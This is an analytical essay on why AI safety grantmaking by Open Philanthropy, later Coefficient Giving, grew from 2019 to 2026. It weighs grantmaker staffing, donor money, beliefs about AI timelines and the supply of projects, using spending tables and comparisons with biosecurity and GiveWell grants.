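| 2025 | Technical grants, forecast that autumn | Over $130 million, then over $140 million | Two job advertisements |
| 2025 | All technical giving | $157 million | Berger, March 2026 |
| 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
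| 2025 | The same | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | The same, forecast | Over $1 billion | The same |
| August 2026 | The same | $352 million | The same |
| 2024 | Biosecurity | $30 million | The same |
| 2025 | Biosecurity | $65 million | The same |
| 2026, to early September | Biosecurity | Over $150 million | The same |

The three figures for technical giving in 2024 range from $40 million to $50 million, and nobody has explained the difference. Technical giving in 2025 was 3.9 times the lowest figure and 3.1 times the highest. The $46 million figure is the best starting point, because Berger gave it in the same sentence as the $157 million for 2025 and probably counted both in the same way.

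The wider AI total is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving described it as covering technical safety, security and field-building, and did not mention governance. In November 2025 it expected its whole GCR division to move over $500 million that year, but the AI and biosecurity totals for 2025 add up to $416 million. Governance grants, forecasting grants or capacity building unrelated to AI could explain the gap of at least $84 million, or the estimate could have been too high. Growth within one series is therefore more reliable evidence than a comparison between two.

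All these totals count commitments, so years with many long grants look large. The 2026 grants to Redwood Research (over $70 million for two years) and Epoch AI ($68 million for three) add about $138 million to that year's commitments, but spread evenly over their terms, they come to about $58 million a year. A funder that switched from one-year to two-year grants would double its commitments in the year of the switch without giving any group more to spend per year.

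#### Why public databases show less

Adding up the grants in the funder's public database gives a different answer. Berger explained in March 2025 that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for their gifts. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, more than twice the 2024 amount. Berger was considering dropping the database, since it almost duplicated one that Good Ventures kept.

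Some of the funder's AI grants are also private. By one outside count, Coefficient Giving's AI fund and its fund for other GCR opportunities made 226 public grants in 2025. The technical team alone made more than 200 grants that year, and the capacity building team has often made hundreds of small awards, so the public list almost certainly omits many grants. Even so, the listed grants total about $400 million, more than the official AI total of $351 million, presumably because the two funds also pay for work outside that total.

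### What each explanation predicts

| If this limited spending | AI grants should rise | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker capacity | After hiring, by a similar proportion | Teams that hired and teams that did not |
| Money | When the donors become richer or keener to give | Causes that need little staff time |
| Beliefs about AI | After leaders revise their estimates | Causes unrelated to AI |
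| Supply of projects | When new groups appear | Years in which staff numbers were steady |

The explanations overlap. If grantmakers can find more founders by searching longer, as Muehlhauser argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a rise in fundable projects may be a delayed result of hiring. A belief in shorter AI timelines may also lead grantmakers to hire.

### 2019 to 2022: grants outgrew staff

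Grants across the GCR portfolio rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of program staff only doubled, according to Berger. In 2022, the average staff member was handling at least 3.5 times as much money as in 2019.

Logarithms give a fair way to divide growth between two factors that multiply each other:

**ln(growth in grants) = ln(growth in staff) + ln(growth in grants per person)**

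For sevenfold growth in grants, the left side is about 1.95. Staff growth contributes 0.69 of that, or about 36%, and growth in grants per person contributes 1.25. If grants grew eightfold, staff growth's share is exactly one-third.

With ordinary subtraction, the share of growth attributed to staffing depends on which change is counted first. Suppose grants rise from $1 million to $7 million because staff double and grants per person rise 3.5 times. If staff double first, that adds $1 million of the $6 million increase, or 17%. If grants per person rise first, total grants reach $3.5 million, and doubling the staff then adds another $3.5 million, or 58%. The logarithmic share is the same in either order.

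The split is arithmetic and does not show what caused the growth. Without the new staff, the existing team might have made even larger grants, or it might have made far fewer. Berger also gave only ratios, so one unusually large grant in 2022, or unusually little grantmaking in 2019, could have exaggerated the growth.

Still, a strict version of the capacity explanation fails for these years. If staff time had set a fixed ceiling, spending could only have doubled, but it grew sevenfold, so something else let each person move much more money. FTX's promises had made resources look abundant and lowered the funder's bar, and the donors' assets did not start to fall until 2022. The set of fundable projects was also growing by around 50% a year, on Berger's estimate, or 3.4 times over three years. That is close to the rise in grants per person, though the match may be a coincidence. Growth in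 projects of 3.4 times could explain sevenfold spending only if Open Philanthropy also lowered its bar or had left many good projects unfunded in 2019.

Revised AI timelines do not explain the growth in spending well. Cotra's large revision came in August 2022, when most of the growth had already happened. Karnofsky had estimated since 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Leaders may have become more worried in private, but the published estimates did not change enough, or early enough, to produce a sevenfold rise in spending.

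Berger took the same ratio as a sign that hiring had been too slow, but an efficient team could have the same ratio as an overworked one. More money, a lower bar for funding and more projects most likely drove spending up to 2022, with hiring playing a smaller part. The strain on staff that Berger described could have built up gradually and begun to limit grants only near the end of that period.

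### 2022 to 2024: a very small technical team

The technical team is a cleaner test because it lost its experienced grantmakers in 2021. If their time had limited spending, technical giving should have fallen, but it was higher in 2022 and 2023 than before.

The supply of projects is a better explanation here, because even a depleted team can spend more when a field produces new groups that are obviously worth supporting. Most of Cotra's grants went to groups that had not existed before 2021, or to research that had only become practical in the previous year or two. Karnofsky had also made some of the larger grants himself in the interim, so a senior leader could direct a lot of money in a few hours.

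But in the following years, once Cotra was in charge, technical giving closely tracked the number of people on her team and the team that succeeded it.

| Period | Technical giving | People on the team | Giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, to mid-October | About $25 million | 1 for nearly all of it | About $25 million |
| 2024 | $46 million | About 2 | About $23 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | 6 by November | About $26 million |

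The capacity explanation predicts this stability, but the table overstates it. The 2023 figure covers nine and a half months, and at the same pace Cotra would have recommended about $32 million over the full year. The 2024 headcount comes from Mendel's statement that the team had roughly tripled by late 2025. Favaloro was also building a new technical team during 2024, and nobody published his recruits' start dates.

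According to Berger, the team spent roughly $25 million, or about half of its technical giving in 2024, on better benchmarks for AI agents. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals on that subject by March 2024, in a much narrower call than the general one that Cotra said she could not staff. A small team could thus spend heavily in one area by neglecting others. Total spending would not show that neglect, so a rise in spending does not rule out a shortage of staff.

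#### Hiring before spending in 2023

In 2023 the GCR division recruited for future growth, but Berger reported that its grants had not yet increased much. This counts against the idea that spending simply followed beliefs, since Cotra had already shortened her timelines and ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate.

The higher cost-effectiveness bar and the shortage of staff could each have held grants down, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. The evidence for 2023 supports only the conclusion that greater concern about AI was not enough by itself to raise spending within a year.

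Across the whole organisation, giving seems to have risen after hiring did. Staff numbers grew by around 40% during 2024, from just over 100 to nearly 150, but giving was flat or falling that year. Annual giving had exceeded $750 million in 2023 and was probably around $670 million in 2024, an estimate based on its rise of over 50% to more than $1 billion in 2025.

New grantmakers need time to learn a field before they can defend large grants, so a delay of about a year between hiring and spending is plausible. But Berger did not say how many of the 2024 newcomers were grantmakers, and the totals for 2023 and 2025 may use different definitions. Global health grants, which can be very large, also affect the organisation-wide totals far more than one AI recruit does.

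### 2025: the best year for the capacity explanation

By Mendel's account in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, the technical team tripled its headcount while its giving grew 3.4 times, from $46 million to $157 million. On the logarithmic split, staff growth accounts for about 90% of the increase in giving. The share is 80% if the starting total, for 2024, was $40 million and 96% if it was $50 million.

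Small changes in the headcount affect the staff share more than the choice of total does. If the team started with three people instead of two, its headcount only doubled, and staff growth explains about 56% of the increase. The share is the same if the team started with two people but averaged four over the year because some of the six arrived late. Staff growth therefore accounts for between half and nearly all of the increase.

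The rest of the AI portfolio is a more useful comparison. Subtracting technical giving from the wider AI total leaves $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025.

| Part of the AI total | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical giving | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Everything else | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |

Giving grew much faster in the team known to have tripled its staff than in the rest of the portfolio. If more money or shorter AI timelines had caused that growth, the rest should have grown about as fast, because the teams shared the same main donors and all heard the news about timelines. This comparison assumes that Coefficient Giving counted all technical giving within the wider total, and it does not account for hiring by the other teams, which nobody has reported for that year.

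One belief did apply mainly to technical work. Berger recalled that by early 2025 the funder had come to see technical research as more productive than its disappointing past grants had suggested. Without that change of view, the team of six probably would not have tripled its giving.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy launched an open call through which it initially aimed to spend at least $40 million within a few months. The call helped raise its giving to technical research that year to almost four times that amount. The team also sped up its approval process for the call. A larger staff made the call possible, but the applications and faster approvals also raised spending. Hiring, a better opinion of technical research and the call reinforced one another.

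Changes in beliefs about general AI timelines fit the spending less well. Berger already said in March 2025 that timelines seemed shorter, but a year later he said he had only recently been struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow. The leaders and AI team heads had paid more attention to short timelines "in recent months", which means mostly after the 2025 grants.

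#### The money available in 2025

The donors' wealth did not limit AI grants in 2025. Late that year, Forbes India estimated Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, in addition to the roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures. The couple gave over $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, just under 3% of the combined $21 billion. At the 5% real return that Karnofsky assumed in his planning, their wealth would grow by about $1 billion a year, faster than they were giving it away.

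They could still have chosen to limit AI grants for other reasons, such as caution about the returns. That March, Berger had said Good Ventures was nearing a level of spending that would use up the fortune within its founders' lifetimes, so the existing pace may have seemed about right to them. Outside donors also gave at least $100 million more through the organisation in 2025 than in 2024, though Berger did not say how much of the increase went to AI.

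The capacity explanation partly holds for technical safety in 2025. Most of the growth in spending probably required hiring, but the leaders' new confidence in technical research also gave the larger team work it wanted to fund. Too little is known about staffing in the rest of the AI portfolio to say whether the explanation holds there.

### 2026: spending outran hiring

If AI commitments reach $1 billion in 2026, they will have grown 2.85 times in a year. The division had about 20 people on its grantmaking teams in autumn 2023 and probably more by the start of 2026. Even from a base of 20, it would need 57 to keep commitments per grantmaker steady. The spring hiring round advertised only a little over ten posts across five teams, some for generalists and biosecurity staff.

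Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people that year across all its work. If all of them joined and nobody left, the organisation would grow by less than half, since it already had nearly 150 staff at the end of 2024. The AI teams may have grown faster than the whole organisation. The table shows how much of the 2026 increase would be due to staff growth under different assumptions.

| Growth in AI staff during 2026 | Share of spending growth from staff |
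|---|---|
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 66% |
| 185% | 100% |

The timing is stronger evidence than these percentages. On 12 March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Two months later, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. Applications for the spring hiring round were still open when he wrote, so nobody hired through it could have contributed to the change in outlook, although people who joined in 2025 might have.

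Berger was being cautious and said he hoped the total would rise, so the two forecasts may have differed less than they appear to. But the division evidently managed to give much more without waiting for new hires. Coefficient Giving wrote that quicker investigations and approvals that spring, along with other changes, "enable each grantmaker to do much more", but would not be enough for its plans.

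Larger grants had a similar effect. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $298 million, almost 30% of the billion dollars expected for the year. Only four grantmakers recommended the Redwood and Epoch grants, which total $138 million, though others helped with checks and approval. Coefficient Giving did not say whether all three grants were made in August. If they were, they would make up about 85% of that month's record total.

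The 2026 figures therefore weaken the claim that only more hiring could raise spending. Within six months of Berger's March letter, Coefficient Giving's AI teams were on course to give far more per person. The letter had already described the funder as unusual among foundations of similar size because it both moved more money and made many grants per employee, which might have suggested that its staff were near their limit. Few of the changes that made the increase possible depended on a larger staff, so the funder could probably have made some of them earlier.

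Staff time may still have mattered, even though spending did not follow headcount. Coefficient Giving had raised the dollars it granted per staff hour, and a shortage of staff gave it a strong reason to do so. Spending did follow capacity, if capacity includes dollars granted per staff hour as well as the number of staff.

80,000 Hours was more pessimistic in 2026, warning that limited grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new AI safety money for years. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the writer used to work there. Its warning covered money from many new donors, who may have no experienced staff. Coefficient Giving's growth suggests that an established team can raise its spending much faster than the warning implied, at least for a year and when some of the grants are very large.

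AI tools could also have let each grantmaker do more, but Webster called his colleagues' examples "nascent", so the tools probably explain at most a small part of what happened in 2026.

Beliefs and money are more plausible explanations for this year's spending than for 2025's. The leaders paid more attention to short timelines just before the increase, and Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Both could have persuaded the leaders to accept lighter vetting and bigger grants. The AI figures alone cannot show which mattered more, but grants to other causes offer some evidence.

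### Biosecurity as a comparison

Biosecurity grants come from the same division and mostly the same donors, and they grew at least as fast as AI grants. If AI timelines were the main reason for higher spending, biosecurity grants should have grown more slowly.

| Growth | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 2025 to 2026 | About 2.85 times, forecast | Over 2.3 times by early September |

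At the same monthly pace, biosecurity grants would reach about $215 million by the end of 2026, or 3.3 times the 2025 total. The close match suggests a cause common to both fields, which could be the donors' wish to give faster, the faster approvals or new leadership. Emily Oehlsen took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025, so both fields had the same new head when their grants rose sharply. Hiring could also have raised both totals, because the division recruited for both teams together.

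The match in numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI is one of the reasons to worry about biological risks. Berger noted in March 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently said their models were approaching risk thresholds for helping with biological weapon design. A funder that came to expect more capable AI soon would want to spend more on biosecurity too, so the same belief could explain both series.

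Biosecurity also had its own reasons to grow. In December 2024, over 30 scientists working with an Open Philanthropy grantee warned about mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. This gave the team a new danger to work on, unrelated to AI timelines. Biosecurity spending also started from a small base, and one or two large grants could double a total of $30 million.

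Comparing the two teams' staff would help, but the public figures are old. The biosecurity team had five people in October 2023. If it was still that size in 2024, it gave about $6 million per person, compared with about $23 million per person on the technical AI team, so staff numbers cannot predict spending across fields, even within one division. Some projects need more study per dollar, and some teams do more work that leads to no grant.

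### Malaria grants as a measure of money

Grants to the charities GiveWell recommends are a better test of the money explanation. GiveWell's staff do most of the research, so Coefficient Giving can raise or cut these grants with little work by its own grantmakers. Beliefs about AI timelines are also a poor reason to send more money to malaria charities.

These grants also respond quickly to a change in the budget. Berger explained that most global health projects offer fairly similar value per dollar and lie close to the funder's bar, so raising or lowering the bar slightly excludes or admits many of them. GCR projects vary much more in value per dollar, so the same change affects fewer.

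| Year | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $350 million |
| 2023 plan for later years | $100 million a year |
| 2024 | $87 million |
| 2026 | $175 million set aside |

The cut after 2022 shows that Open Philanthropy did not have unlimited money to give. If it had only lacked staff, it could have sent the spare money to GiveWell, but the donors kept it for later. A good AI grant would not necessarily have failed for lack of money, because Open Philanthropy had just decided to shift its spending towards catastrophic risks. But unspent AI money was part of a savings plan that also limited spending on other causes.

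By 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money to spend. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would renew and increase its support, setting aside $175 million, twice the 2024 amount. Berger wrote that nearly every fund had a higher budget that year. Coefficient Giving has also announced its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets, made jointly with GiveWell.

If GiveWell's money doubled because of a general wish to give faster, the same wish could explain a doubling of AI spending. But AI commitments were on course to grow about sixfold over the same two years. A doubling is about 39% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so something specific to AI or to the GCR division would have to explain the rest.

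That percentage is only a rough guide. GiveWell said that cuts to government aid in 2025 had increased the need for its charities, which is a separate reason to give them more. The donors might also have doubled their AI giving for reasons unrelated to their general budget. A looser budget evidently contributed to the growth, since even grants that need little staff time doubled. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because spending on AI and biosecurity grew so much faster.

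### Why the data cannot settle more

The wider AI series has three annual figures, one of them a forecast, and so only two growth rates, which are far too few to separate four explanations statistically. The technical series is longer, but its staff numbers come from scattered remarks, and one arrival or departure changes the result when a team has two people.

How well hiring explains spending depends on how long new grantmakers take to become effective. If they take a year, the hires of 2024 explain the grants of 2025, and the hires of 2025 explain some of the grants of 2026. If they take three months, the same hires explain much less. A researcher could find a good fit between staff and spending by choosing the delay after seeing the data. A good test needs each grantmaker's start date and each grant's decision date, and the funder has not published either for a whole team.

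Money and beliefs are also hard to separate because money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, as Stan (2026) observed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. She was referring to the $40 billion a year that Berger expects from new AI wealth. That money cannot have paid for most of the 2026 increase, since the roughly $1 billion for AI was to come from Good Ventures. But the existing donors are also exposed to some degree. Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. They had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy.

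*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) was written by Manifund's founder for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn, like the employees of AI companies, were "pretty leveraged into AI". When AI advances quickly, such donors may become richer, expect transformative AI sooner and see more research worth funding at the same time, so a rise in spending fits every explanation.

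A fall in AI share prices would help distinguish some of these explanations. Chen asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from the chatbot Claude, and would personally have guessed at least that much. In such a crash, donors would have less money and many people would expect advanced AI to arrive later, but the number of grantmakers and their skills would stay the same. If AI grants barely fell, staff time would probably have been the limit before the crash. If AI grants fell steeply, a fall in grants to GiveWell as well would suggest a shortage of money, while a fall in AI grants alone would suggest that donors had changed their minds about AI.
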